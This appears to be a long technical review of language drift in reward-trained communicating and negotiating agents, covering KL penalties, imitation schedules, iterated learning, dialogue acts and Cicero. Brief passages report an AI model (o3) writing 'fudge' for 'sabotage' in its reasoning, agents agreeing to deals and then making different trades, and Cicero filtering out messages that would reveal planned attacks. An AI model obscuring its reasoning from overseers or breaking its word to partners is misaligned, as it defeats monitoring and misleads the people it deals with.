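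A test like this shows that messages contain information, but not that any agent uses it. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes agents whose messages predicted the sender's next action but did not affect the other agent. The sharing pairs did use the information in their messages, since they scored better with symbols than without, though only by four points.

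Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge. Lazaridou and Baroni's (2020) survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, also reports negative results for self-interested agents. Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, argue that this conclusion is too strong. They varied how much a sender's and a receiver's interests overlapped, and found that communication increased with the overlap and could appear even when the two partly competed.

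They then returned to the negotiation game, where they could not reproduce Cao and colleagues' cheap-talk result. They found that one agent did better by hiding its proposal, so it had no reason to communicate. When they changed the rule for ending a game, competing agents did learn to communicate. On their account, agents need not share a reward to learn to communicate, but each must gain from the exchange. Their case is stronger because they tested intermediate degrees of conflict, while Cao and colleagues compared only complete selfishness with complete sharing. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, notes that researchers have rarely studied agents with fully opposed interests, and that agents able to dominate without communicating do not learn to communicate.

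Deal or No Deal lies between the extremes, because both players want a deal but each wants the larger share. It also gives selfish agents more reason to talk than Cao and colleagues' game did. In that game, an agent could close a deal by accepting a proposal it had never seen, while Facebook's agents each had to state the deal separately, and their statements had to match. But neither common nor conflicting interests give agents a reason to prefer English. Agents with common interests gain from any code they share. If conflict makes agents ignore each other's words, the reward no longer depends on which words they use.

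### Cases that test the definition

Traders write "net 30" to mean payment is due within 30 days. An outsider might not understand it, but an agent that learned the phrase from traders' records and uses it with traders has not drifted, because traders use it the same way. The agent's language has to be compared with that of the people it is supposed to bargain with. Shorthand that arises from reward training does count as drift, even when it is harmless. Lu and colleagues mention an agent whose question "is it a cat?" shrank to "is cat?", which anybody can understand.

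People also develop private shorthand with a regular partner, and Lazaridou and colleagues compare the understandings between their agents to this shorthand. A human negotiator normally goes back to ordinary language with a stranger, but an agent that has practised only with its copy has had no chance to learn to do so.

A narrower vocabulary, like higher perplexity, may reflect different decisions rather than worse English. Separating the two possibilities means treating a message as the result of a decision, d, and a choice of wording, m, in a given position, s:

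p(m | s) = Σ_d p(d | s) p(m | d, s)

Reward training may change either factor. If only p(d | s) changes, the agent makes different offers in the same language. Drift is a change in p(m | d, s) that makes the agent's wording of a given offer less like the wording people would use. Counting words across whole conversations doesn't separate changes in the two factors.

A bluff differs from drift because it works only if the partner understands the words in the ordinary way. For example, an agent with no use for the hats might write "I really need the hats" so that it can later give them up in return for the book. If two learning agents bluff like this in every game, each may learn to ignore the sentence or to read it as a request for the book, and its use has then drifted. Lu and colleagues give a related example under the name functional drift, in which an agent agrees on a deal and then carries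 out a different trade. If the training partner has come to expect this, "agreed" no longer means a commitment between them, but if the partner believed it, the agent has broken its word.

Odd wording is harder to classify when it appears in the private reasoning that many recent language models write out before they answer. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Schoen and colleagues that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 consistently wrote "fudge" in its reasoning when it meant "sabotage". This resembles semantic drift, and it could happen as in the signalling game, because the same model writes the reasoning and later reads it, so training changes writer and reader together. But the reasoning is not a message to a bargaining partner, and the wording alone does not show that reward training caused it, since the model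 might have picked up the unusual sense from its training text. Showing drift would require comparing the same model's reasoning before and after reward training.

### What the measures detect

The perplexity scores for the Facebook agents measured how well each agent predicted human messages. Researchers can also reverse the test, using a separate, fixed model of English to measure how probable the agent's own messages are. This is good at catching structural drift. Lazaridou and colleagues report a log-probability of about −8.6 for a speaker trained only to caption pictures, and −442 for one that they then trained for reward, with no language anchor, alongside a listener that was also learning. One of its messages repeated the word "camping" many times. Part of the gap may come from message length, since each additional word lowers the probability of the whole message.

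The same test can miss semantic drift completely. "I'll take the book and you can have the hats" is ordinary English even if the agents have swapped the meanings of the two nouns. When Lee and colleagues rewarded their translation agent for writing probable English, its messages scored well on this measure but lost some of the meaning of the original sentences. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore also measured how probable each message was given the picture it described. In bargaining, the equivalent would be the probability of a message given the division the agent then enters. This probability would be low if the nouns were swapped, but also if the agent bluffed or changed its mind.

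Vocabulary counts are easy to compute, but they can conflict. On one of Lee and colleagues' test sets, reward training with no language anchor increased the number of different words or word pieces the agent used from 2,867 to 3,197, which would suggest richer language. But the average number per sentence fell from 12.0 to 9.2 because the agent was repeating itself. If an agent consistently swaps two equally common words, none of these counts will change.

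The most direct way to detect drift is to give the messages to people and test what they understand. Lazaridou and colleagues trained one speaker from reward alone, together with its listener, and the speaker invented its own code. That listener picked the right picture 98% of the time, but people picked the right one of two pictures only 50% of the time, which is chance. This test can expose any of the three kinds of drift, although it does not show which one is responsible. It also needs a human baseline. On the harder pairs of pictures, people picked the right one 81% of the time when given a randomly chosen human caption, and 97% of the time when given a caption chosen to tell the pictures apart. A speaker that scores 80% with people may therefore be writing good English that leaves out the detail needed to distinguish the pictures.

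The outcome of a negotiation is a poor test of whether people understood the offers. A person who walks away may have misunderstood the offer, or may have understood it and found it insulting. Asking people to state who would get what under each offer distinguishes these cases. Comparing their answers with the division the agent enters would reveal the private meaning of "please" in the earlier example, but not harmless changes such as "is cat?", because people understand them.

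Schoenegger and colleagues propose a test for single words. They show two agents the same series of cases, ask each whether a term applies, and approve the term only if the statistical upper limit on their rate of contradiction is low enough (the threshold was 5% in their simulations). A developer could test "fair split" or "final offer" this way, using a series of proposed divisions. But two copies of an agent that had drifted together would agree and pass, so one of the two participants has to be a person for the test to detect drift from human language.

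## Methods that hold messages near human language

The score in a bargaining game does not depend on whether the agents use English, so a developer who wants English has to add something to training or to the agent that keeps them using it. "Deal or No Deal?" (2017) kept the partner's model fixed during self-play and mixed in training on human dialogues. Later methods change the reward or the training data, or restrict the agent to sentences proposed by a model trained on human dialogue.

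### The KL penalty

A KL penalty is a deduction from the reward that grows as the agent's message probabilities depart from those of a fixed reference model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the two mathematicians who introduced the measure.) For a negotiation agent, the natural reference model is the imitation model it started from. Let π(x) be the probability that the agent sends message x, π₀(x) the probability the reference model gives it, and r(x) the reward. Training then maximizes

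J = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x))

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the agent and the reference model assign the same probability to every message and large when the agent often sends messages that the reference model would almost never send. β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

Without the penalty, the agent does best by sending its highest-scoring message every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best possible agent uses the probabilities

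π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes them add up to one. Putting this formula back into the objective gives

J = β log Z − β Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π*(x))

The agent cannot affect the first term. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between the agent and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so J is highest when π = π*.

Suppose the agent can send only two messages. A garbled one has a reference probability of 0.001 and earns 7 points, while a fluent one has a reference probability of 0.999 and earns 6. At β = 1, the extra point multiplies the odds of the garbled message by e, about 2.7, and the agent sends it about 0.3% of the time. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the agent sends the garbled message about 96% of the time. The two messages are equally likely when β is about 0.145.

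The size of the penalty explains the difference. An agent that always sent the garbled message would have a divergence of log(1/0.001), or about 6.9. At β = 1 it would lose 6.9 points to gain one, but at β = 0.1 it would lose only 0.69. A large enough reward can therefore outweigh the penalty on any message, even nonsense, to which the reference model gives some probability.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the same result for a whole sequence of steps, so x can stand for an entire conversation. But a bargaining agent writes only its own half of the conversation. It cannot directly make a generous reply from the other side more probable, so it may be unable to exactly reach the target that the formula describes.

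### Good English with the wrong meaning

The penalty also depends on what information the reference model receives. Suppose two agents have swapped the meanings of "hats" and "balls". Player A, who values each hat at 3 and each ball at 1, wants the hats and writes "I'd like the balls". A reference model that reads only the text might give "I'd like the hats" and "I'd like the balls" a probability of 5% each, because across many games people ask for both about equally often. The penalty is then the same for either sentence, so it doesn't discourage the swap.

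A reference model that also receives the speaker's values would reflect the fact that people who value hats at 3 and balls at 1 mostly ask for the hats. If it gives the request for hats a probability of 9% and the swapped sentence, which asks for the balls, a probability of 1%, the agent's penalty is larger for the swapped sentence by β log 9, or about 2.2β. At β = 0.1 the difference is only 0.22 points, but the swapped code and English earn the same score in the game, so even a small difference in penalty makes English the better choice.

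The Facebook imitation model received the speaker's values along with the conversation, so it could serve as such a reference. But with the values included, an agent that bluffs by asking for the balls in ordinary English loses the same 0.22 points, because people with its values rarely make that request.

### Rewarding fluent English, then checking it against pictures

Lee and colleagues measured how much meaning a reward for fluency preserves. In their translation game, a sender translates French picture captions into English, and a receiver translates the sender's English into German. The sender's reward is the log-probability that the receiver gives to the correct German sentence, and both agents learn. This reward doesn't directly measure the quality of the English, but the researchers could check how the English had changed by comparing it with existing human translations of the captions.

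Both agents had first learned to translate by training on transcripts of TED talks. The researchers then trained them on the captions in several ways. In one, they added to the reward the log-probability that a separate language model gave to the sender's English. In another, they also rewarded the sender for English that matched the captioned picture, as judged by a model trained to pair pictures with captions, which they call visual grounding. The table gives scores on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a human translation.

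| Training on the captions | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Receiver only, sender frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Game reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Game reward and grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Game reward and Wikipedia language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Game reward, Wikipedia language model and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Game reward and caption language model | 25.05 | 27.66 |
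| Game reward, caption language model and grounding | 26.24 | 27.86 |

The game reward raised the German score by about 8 points and lowered the English score by about 15. Adding the language model restored most of the lost English score and also improved the German, probably because the receiver had originally learned to read ordinary English. A language model trained on picture captions worked better than one trained on Wikipedia. A model trained on both, plus another set of captions, gave an English score of 23.60, lower than the caption model alone. How well the training text matched the task apparently mattered more than how much text there was, which suggests that a bargaining agent needs a reference model trained on bargaining text.

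The language-model reward improved the form of the sentences more than their content. The researchers counted how often the sender used a word of a given type when the human translation contained it. With the Game reward alone, the sender reproduced 57% of determiners (words like "the"), 38% of nouns and 32% of adjectives. With the language model, it reproduced 72% of determiners, but only 39% of nouns and 21% of adjectives. Given a caption about an old man in a black jacket, it wrote a passable sentence that left out the jacket's colour. Adding grounding restored "black" and raised the share of adjectives to 33%. The researchers also found no swaps like "punk" for "child" in the grounded agents, though they had seen them in agents trained without grounding.

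The gain from grounding is smaller and less certain than the gain from the language model. Each score averages three runs, and the gain of about 2 points with the Wikipedia model is similar to the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues report a statistically significant difference, but their test compared sentences from one median run of each kind, so it could not account for that variation. The best evidence that grounding helps is that it improved English with all four language models they tried, by 1.1 to 2.0 points.

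When agents bargain over books and hats, there is no picture to check their messages against. A developer could instead train a separate model on human negotiations to infer from a message which objects the writer wants, then freeze that model and reward the agent when the inference is right. This would discourage the agent from writing "hats" when it means books, but it would also reward the agent for revealing what it wants, which a negotiator often has good reason to hide.

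A KL penalty combines a reward for messages to which the reference model assigns high probability with a reward for variety. If the agent is rewarded only for probable English, it does best by settling on the single message with the highest total of game score and fluency. Lee and colleagues added a separate bonus for variety, but their fluency-trained sender still overused common words and, especially, quotation marks.

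Lu and colleagues later tried both the full KL penalty and the fluency reward alone in the same game, using a reference model that had learned only from English captions and did not receive the French sentence. The full KL penalty did worse than no penalty in both English and German, at every strength they tried. They blamed the variety part of the penalty, which encouraged the sender to explore. The fluency reward alone did better than no penalty, though the English still drifted. The reference model could not measure whether the English meant the same as the French, so these results are little evidence of how the KL penalty would do with a reference model that can.

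### Alternating practice with human examples

A developer can keep training the agent on human examples while it practises for reward, instead of adding a penalty. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues call such combinations supervised self-play in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (2020). The 2017 schedule of four reward updates to one imitation update is one example.

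Imitation updates are good at keeping human sentences available to the agent but weaker at suppressing any particular odd message. If an agent shifts 10% of its probability to a new garbled message and scales everything else down to make room, every human sentence becomes 10% less probable. The imitation loss (the average negative log-probability of the human examples) then rises by −log 0.9, about 0.11, however strange the garbled message is. A KL penalty, by contrast, is larger for stranger messages. The KL divergence from the reference model is about 1.1 if that model gives the message a probability of one in a million and about 1.7 if it gives one in a billion.

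Lowe and colleagues studied the order in which to combine imitation and self-play, using two cooperative games. In one, a speaker names the properties of an object; in the other, it describes a picture in English and a listener picks that picture out of ten. In both games, the listener did better when training on human-language examples came before self-play rather than after it.

A small version of the object game, with ten values and ten words, shows why the order of training matters. Examples in the target language covered only some of the words. When the agents learned from the examples first, self-play matched the remaining words to the remaining values. When self-play came first, the agents invented a complete code, and the examples then corrected only the words they covered. Some corrected words now had the same meaning as words already in use, and the code stopped working.

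In the picture game, however, imitation followed by a single long stretch of self-play did not work well, and alternating between the two worked much better. The listener's accuracy on human captions usually fell after each block of self-play, then rose past its earlier level after the next block of imitation. Freezing the speaker during self-play helped slightly. The differences between the alternating schedules were small, and Lowe and colleagues say the ranking may not hold in other tasks.

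Training 50 pairs of agents separately and then training one new agent to imitate them all gave better results. Separate runs pick up different quirks, so the new agent presumably learns mostly what the runs have in common. All the tests measured how well a listener understood descriptions in the target language. They did not measure whether people could understand the speaker, which matters most for an agent that has to write offers.

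### Seeded iterated learning

Lu and colleagues took a different approach, based on a theory of how human languages stay regular. In iterated learning, each generation learns its language from a limited number of examples produced by the previous one. Regular patterns survive because a learner can work them out from a few examples, while irregular ones tend to disappear. Seeded iterated learning starts this process from agents that already know a human language, and in the translation game each round goes as follows:

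1. Copy the current sender and receiver. The copies become the teachers and the originals the students.
2. Let the two teachers play the game together for 4,000 updates, with both learning from the reward.
3. Have the teacher sender translate French captions, using the English it considers most probable.
4. Train the student sender to imitate these translations for 200 updates, then give the student receiver 300 updates to adapt to the new sender.

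The students then begin the next round. In ordinary iterated learning, every student starts untrained, but here that would discard the English already learned. Lu and colleagues also tried resetting the student to the original human-trained model in each round, but the German translations soon stopped improving. So they carried the same student over from round to round.

The short lesson in the fourth step is supposed to work as a filter, because the student should pick up the teacher's regular habits before its quirks. Two observations support this. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. And when the researchers stopped the loop after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary reward training, the English deteriorated quickly, which showed that the pressure to drift had been present throughout.

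The results below come from five runs of each method. The last column shows how often a separate model, given the sender's English, picked the right picture out of 20. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

| Training on the captions | English BLEU | German BLEU | Right picture found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.39 | 15.68 | 21.9% |
| Game reward only | 14.50 | 27.11 | 9.7% |
| Reward and imitation, imitation weight 0.1 | 19.16 | 27.43 | 13.6% |
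| Reward and imitation, imitation weight 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 | 23.7% |
| Reward and imitation, imitation weight 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning kept the English intact and produced the best German. However, it beat supervised self-play with an imitation weight of 1 by only about one point on German, and it was slightly worse on both measures of English. It made the sentences more fluent but did not make them match the pictures any better. This fits the idea that the method filters out irregularities. It also suggests a weakness, because a teacher that consistently swapped "hats" and "balls" would still be using a regular language, which the student could learn as easily as English.

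A small test with 22 people did not settle whether seeded iterated learning or supervised self-play produces better English. When the participants could see the French original, they preferred seeded iterated learning in 63% of comparisons, but there were too few comparisons to rule out chance. They clearly preferred both methods to training on the game reward alone.

The choice of method also depends on how long training lasts, because the scores in the table were taken when each run's German was best. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, trained for longer and found that agents using supervised self-play suddenly lost their English after about 150,000 steps. Giving imitation more weight only delayed the collapse and lowered the German score. When the collapse came, the updates for reward and for imitation began to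 pull the sender in opposite directions. The researchers suspect this happened because the human examples came from TED talks, while the game used picture captions. If so, the problem should be milder in Deal or No Deal, where the human examples come from people playing the same game.

Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse but became worse at predicting human-written sentences, perhaps because its training never returned to human text. The follow-up therefore added imitation of human examples to the teacher's training. The combined method also avoided the collapse, matched the other methods in German and had the best English BLEU score. It predicted human sentences better than seeded iterated learning did, but not as well as supervised self-play.

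### Choosing among a human-trained model's sentences

Lazaridou and colleagues protected the language model from reward training by keeping it frozen. In their picture game, a captioning model trained on human captions received only the target picture and proposed 20 captions. A separate reranker received both pictures and chose which caption to send. Only the reranker was trained on the reward, so the reward could affect which caption the speaker picked but not what the captioning model could write.

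When the speaker chooses from 20 sampled candidates, a garbled message with a probability of 0.001 appears among them about 2% of the time (1 − 0.999²⁰), so the speaker cannot send it more often than that, however high its reward. Under the KL penalty with β = 0.1, one extra point of reward was enough to raise its probability to 96%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that taking the highest-reward candidate from several comes close to the most reward that any method can achieve for a given divergence from the reference model.

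Lazaridou and colleagues tested the speakers with people, collecting 400 answers for each speaker. The results below are for pairs of similar pictures. The trained listener is the one that learned together with the speaker.

| Speaker | Trained listener correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Reward only | 82% | 62% |
| Reward with KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
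| Reward and captioning, low captioning weight | 94% | 71% |
| Reward and captioning, equal weights | 90% | 69% |
| Reranker that scores captions directly | 92% | 81% |
| Reranker that predicts the listener's choice | 83% | 86% |

All the speakers whose language model was trained for reward did worse with people than the captioning model, which had no reward training. The KL penalty made this gap smaller but did not eliminate it. Speakers trained by supervised self-play were excellent with their own listener but mediocre with people. Only the rerankers did better than the captioning model, and of those in the table, only the last did so by a statistically significant margin. That reranker estimates how likely a listener is to choose the target after reading each caption, and combines that estimate with the probability the captioning model assigns to the caption.

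Freezing a listener that had learned from human captions helped some of the other speakers. The KL-penalty speaker's score with people rose from 69% to 75%, still below the original 78%. The score of the reranker that scores captions directly rose from 81% to 86%, while that of the reranker that predicts the listener's choice barely changed, at 87%.

Reranking does not rule out drift. The captioning model sometimes makes mistakes, and a reranker can learn to favour a useful one, as when one speaker used "tree" to refer to the ground. A reranker can also give a private meaning to a true and fluent sentence, as the "Mike has a hat" example showed. Reranking also depends on the quality of the candidates. Lazaridou and colleagues expect poor results from a general language model that knows little about the situation, since its 20 sentences may all be unsuitable for the task.

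### What staying close costs

Human messages mostly work well in these cooperative games because a person who describes a picture or translates a caption is already trying to do what the reward measures. An agent that stays close to human language therefore loses little reward. In bargaining, however, the reference model has also learned from people's concessions, and the Facebook imitation model gave in too easily.

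Suppose the reference model accepts an offer worth 5 points 90% of the time and makes a counter-offer, which earns an average of 7 points, the other 10%. With a KL penalty at β = 1, which kept the garbled message down to 0.3%, the best possible agent makes the counter-offer only 45% of the time. It averages 5.9 points instead of the 7 it could earn by always making the counter-offer. Korbak and colleagues write that an agent must almost always sacrifice some reward in this way to stay close to its reference. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also notes that a strong penalty permits only a modest change from the original model.

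A weaker penalty works better here. At β = 0.4, the agent makes the counter-offer 94% of the time and sends the garbled message about 1% of the time. But this relies on the counter-offer being a hundred times more common than the garbled message in the reference model. If people so rarely make some tough offer that it too has a probability of 0.001, and it earns one extra point, the formula gives it the same probability as the garbled message at every β. The penalty treats a sentence that is rare because it is bad English the same as one that is rare because few people bargain that way.

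The other methods have versions of the same problem. Among the trained agents in the translation game, the one with the largest imitation weight produced the best English and the worst German. That rare tough offer would appear among a reranker's 20 candidates in only 2% of turns. Seeded iterated learning has no fixed reference model, so weak habits could fade over many rounds, but its teacher passes on only its most probable messages. In Deal or No Deal, the most probable message is often an acceptance, so the student could learn to concede even more often unless the reward had already made acceptances rare.

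Lee, Lu, Lowe, Lazaridou and their colleagues all tested their methods on games in which both agents wanted the same result, not on bargaining. The closest evidence from negotiation is the 2017 work, which mixed reward and imitation updates. Lowe and colleagues describe the resulting agents as drastically better negotiators that avoided language drift, but the better scores came mainly from games against the frozen imitation model.

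## Separating the choice of offer from the choice of words

A KL penalty discourages a rare tough offer as much as an equally rare garbled sentence. Developers can avoid this by splitting the agent into two parts. The first learns from reward which move to make, such as a counter-offer of $35. The second, which the reward never changes, puts that move into words using either a model trained on human dialogue or sentences written by people. In the earlier formula for a message, training can then change the decision, p(d | s), but not the wording, p(m | d, s). The agent could make the tough offer in every game and still word it as people do.

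### From an act to a sentence

In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues built an agent of this kind from a parser, a manager and a generator. Suppose the agent is selling a desk lamp listed at $40, and the buyer writes, "It looks a bit worn. How about $25?"

1. The parser uses hand-written rules to reduce the message to a coarse dialogue act, which consists of an intent and any details such as a price. Nobody has mentioned a price before, so the act is propose(25).
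2. The manager, a small neural network, reads the acts so far and chooses the next one, counter(35). It handles prices on a scale from the seller's bottom line, which the researchers set at 70% of the listing price, up to the listing price itself. Here $28 is 0 and $40 is 1, so $35 is about 0.58.
3. The generator searches for messages in which people answered a proposal with a counter-offer. It prefers those that followed a message like the buyer's, and samples one from the best matches. If it picks "I could do [price] if you can pick it up today", it fills in the blank and sends "I could do $35 if you can pick it up today."

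Only the manager learns from reward. It chooses among fewer than ten intents and a range of prices, but not the wording, so the sentences stay readable whatever it learns. However, an intent and a price leave out much of what an offer can contain. The manager chose the $35, but the condition about picking up the lamp today came with the retrieved sentence, and a buyer who needs delivery might refuse because of it.

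### Bargaining over Craigslist items

The researchers wanted richer conversations than books, hats and balls produce. They took 1,402 ads from the classifieds website Craigslist and collected 6,682 dialogues by paying people to play buyer and seller. Both players saw the listing price, and the buyer also had a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of it. Messages averaged 15.5 words, about twice as many as in Deal or No Deal. People praised their goods, offered free delivery and, in one case, pleaded for a lower price on behalf of a sick mother.

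He et al. trained one agent that chose words and another that chose dialogue acts. Each learned first by imitation and then for reward against a frozen partner that had been trained by imitation. When bargaining over Craigslist items, an agent scored 1 if it got its own target price, 0 at the midpoint between the two sides' targets, and −1 if there was no deal. Crowd workers then bargained with the agents and rated how reasonably human their behaviour was, from 1 to 5.

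| Negotiator | Craigslist rating | Craigslist score | Craigslist agreement rate | Deal or No Deal rating | Deal or No Deal agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% | 4.6 | 78% |
| Words, imitation only | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% | 3.8 | 70% |
| Acts, imitation only | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% | 3.2 | 67% |
| Words, trained for own score | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% | 1.7 | 33% |
| Acts, trained for own score | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% | 2.8 | 38% |
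| Acts, imitation with hand-written rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% | 4.2 | 72% |

Reward training damaged the word-based agent's language far more than the act-based agent's. On Craigslist, three sentences made up 81.6% of the word-based agent's messages, and it nearly always opened with "i can pick it up" before naming its target price. The act-based agent kept using a variety of human sentences. When the researchers rewarded agents for prolonging the conversation, the act-based agent learned to ask more questions, while the word-based one repeated "it's in good condition condition."

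However, the act-based agent bargained badly. The Craigslist scores appear to cover only completed deals, since an agent that failed in most games could not otherwise average 1.00. If each failure counts as −1, as it did in training, reward training lowered the act-based agent's average with people from −0.11 to −0.56. The agent had learned the degenerate tactic of insisting on its offer, which it did in ordinary English. According to He and colleagues, the imitation model often gave in after a few turns of this, whereas people became annoyed.

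The agent with the best balance of rating, score and agreement rate had no reward training. It learned from human dialogues to predict its next intent, and when it made a counter-offer, a hand-written rule split the difference between the two sides' prices. Because the acts were readable, a rule could add the willingness to compromise that reward-trained agents had lost.

The word-based results also fill a gap in the 2017 evidence by showing that freezing the partner was not enough to keep the agent's conversation natural. For Deal or No Deal, He and colleagues used the Facebook team's code with a frozen partner but without the imitation updates, and the agent ended up repeating sentences such as "i need the ball". The comparison also somewhat favours acts, because the word-based agent lacked the imitation updates, one of the two language anchors its designers had used.

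### Learning the acts from data

Someone has to write the list of acts and the parsing rules, and a list that suits Craigslist will leave out acts that other negotiations need. In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) let a neural network develop its own acts, called latent actions. In their best version for Deal or No Deal, each action is a code with ten positions, each with one of 20 values. The network's encoder reads the conversation and chooses a code, and its decoder turns the code into a sentence.

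The encoder and decoder first train together on human dialogues. The codes have no preassigned meanings, but the decoder can reproduce the human reply only if the code carries useful information about it. Reward training then changes the encoder and leaves the decoder fixed.

This worked only after two adjustments to the imitation stage. The first was to train the decoder on the encoder's own codes. When it was trained instead on codes from a helper network that had already seen the human reply, it later performed poorly with the encoder's codes, and its perplexity on human messages was about 80, compared with 5.35. The second was to keep the encoder from using only a few codes, because using so few left too little variety to explore during reward training. Without this change, the best reward was 4.23 instead of 7.27.

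The comparison below uses Deal or No Deal, with a frozen imitation model as the partner in both training and testing. The word-based agent received one imitation update after every four reward updates, as in the 2017 paper, and the latent-action agent received none.

| Agent | Reward | Agreement rate | Perplexity on human messages | Different messages used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, imitation only | 3.75 | 59% | 5.23 | 109 |
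| Latent actions, imitation only | 2.65 | 41% | 5.35 | 58 |
| Words, after reward training | 7.61 | 86% | 8.23 | 5 |
| Latent actions, after reward training | 7.27 | 87% | 6.14 | 202 |

The word-based agent earned slightly more than the latent-action agent but used only five different messages. In one sample game it wrote "I need the hat and ball" three times, and its partner eventually gave up the hat, which was worth 6 of the partner's 10 points. The latent-action agent asked about preferences, varied its requests and offered its partner the remaining items. Zhao and colleagues did not test either agent with people, so it is unclear whether the greater variety made the latent-action agent a better negotiator.

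The latent-action agent's perplexity rose from 5.35 to 6.14. The decoder did not change, so the increase came entirely from the encoder choosing different codes. Lewis and colleagues had warned in 2017 that changed decisions could have this effect.

### Why fewer, larger choices reduce drift

A human dialogue in Deal or No Deal has about 50 words, so each player writes about 25 words in three or four messages. An agent that chooses each word receives one score for about 25 choices, most of which had little effect on the result. An agent that chooses one act per message makes three or four choices, and each is more likely to have affected the deal.

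Separating the two choices also leaves far fewer possible mistakes. The game's human dialogues contain 2,719 different words, which can form about 3 × 10²⁷ strings of eight words, nearly all of them nonsense. With hand-made acts and retrieved sentences, every choice leads to something a person wrote, so an agent can try unusual strategies without producing strange English.

The most important protection is keeping the decoder, which produces the words, fixed so that reward updates cannot change it. A word-based agent uses the same parameters for all its messages, so an update that makes "I need the ball" more likely can also change how the agent words a question or a refusal.

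Latent actions protect the wording less than retrieved sentences do. Ten positions with 20 values each allow about 10¹³ codes, but the human dialogues contain fewer than 40,000 messages, so the decoder was never trained on most of the codes the encoder could produce. Zhao and colleagues found that training was unstable when they replaced the discrete codes with continuous numbers, and suspected that the reward was pushing the encoder into regions the decoder had not learned.

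They also tested discrete codes on MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about services such as train bookings. After reward training, the latent-action and word-based agents had almost the same success rate, about 79%. The word-based agent's BLEU score against the human replies fell from 18.9 to 1.4 as it learned to list train details that satisfied the scoring program. The latent-action agent's score fell from 19.1 to 12.8, and its replies remained readable but became somewhat less like what people wrote.

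### Cicero

Cicero applied the same division to Diplomacy, a much harder game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. A player often needs support from another player's units to make progress, but no promise is binding.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) had already shown, with its agent DORA, that self-play without human data was not enough. A single DORA agent playing against agents trained on human games did no better than average, and a single one of those agents playing against copies of DORA lost by a wide margin.

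In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues therefore kept Cicero's strategy near human play with a planning method called piKL. It predicts what each player i will do by assuming that the player maximizes

U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here π_i is the player's probabilities for different orders, π_−i is everyone else's, and u_i is the player's expected value. The reference model τ_i imitates human orders, and λ sets how closely the player follows it. This is a KL penalty on moves instead of words, with λ in place of β, so each player's best response has the same form as before. The player chooses order a with probability proportional to τ_i(a) exp(Q_i(a)/λ), where Q_i(a) is the order's value against the others' predicted play. The method repeatedly calculates these responses and averages them into its predictions.

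Suppose a neighbour has promised to withdraw. People in that position withdraw 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, but attacking is worth 0.1 more. With λ at 0.1, one such calculation raises the chance of an attack to about 23%, which reflects both human habit and the gain from attacking. For its own final orders, Cicero used a much smaller λ of 0.003. At that value, an order that people choose a hundred times less often than another needs to be worth only about 0.014 more (0.003 × log 100) to be selected.

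Messages affect the plan by changing the reference model's predictions. In one example, Cicero, playing France, proposes a truce to England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and pulls back its own fleet. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and prepares to defend. If England demands that France also leave two valuable territories, Cicero keeps its armies there because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

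Cicero learned the value of different positions by self-play, in which the models for all seven players learned while the human reference model stayed fixed. These practice games contained no messages, because simulating the conversations would have taken too much computation. The game reward therefore never trained the model that wrote Cicero's messages. That model learned by imitating nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games.

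#### Turning plans into messages

Cicero's strategy module passes its plan to the dialogue model as an intent, a set of orders for Cicero and the player it is addressing. The intent contains the orders Cicero currently plans to give and, for the recipient, the orders most useful to Cicero among those the recipient is reasonably likely to accept. If the plan is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

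To teach the model this connection, the researchers had to label old messages with intents. They trained a separate model on games in which the players seemed truthful, and used it to infer what orders each message implied. They could not use the orders players eventually gave as labels, because players lie and change their minds. On a small test set, the inferred labels matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method. Experts later judged 93% of the dialogue model's messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% for a version that was given the board but not the intent.

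Training on human messages kept reward from corrupting Cicero's language, but the model could still make mistakes, so Cicero needed filters. One group of classifiers caught 83% of nonsensical messages in a test. Another filter removed messages that contradicted the intent, though it caught only 65% of those that experts had marked. A third rejected messages that would lower the expected value of Cicero's plan, for example by warning the target of a planned attack.

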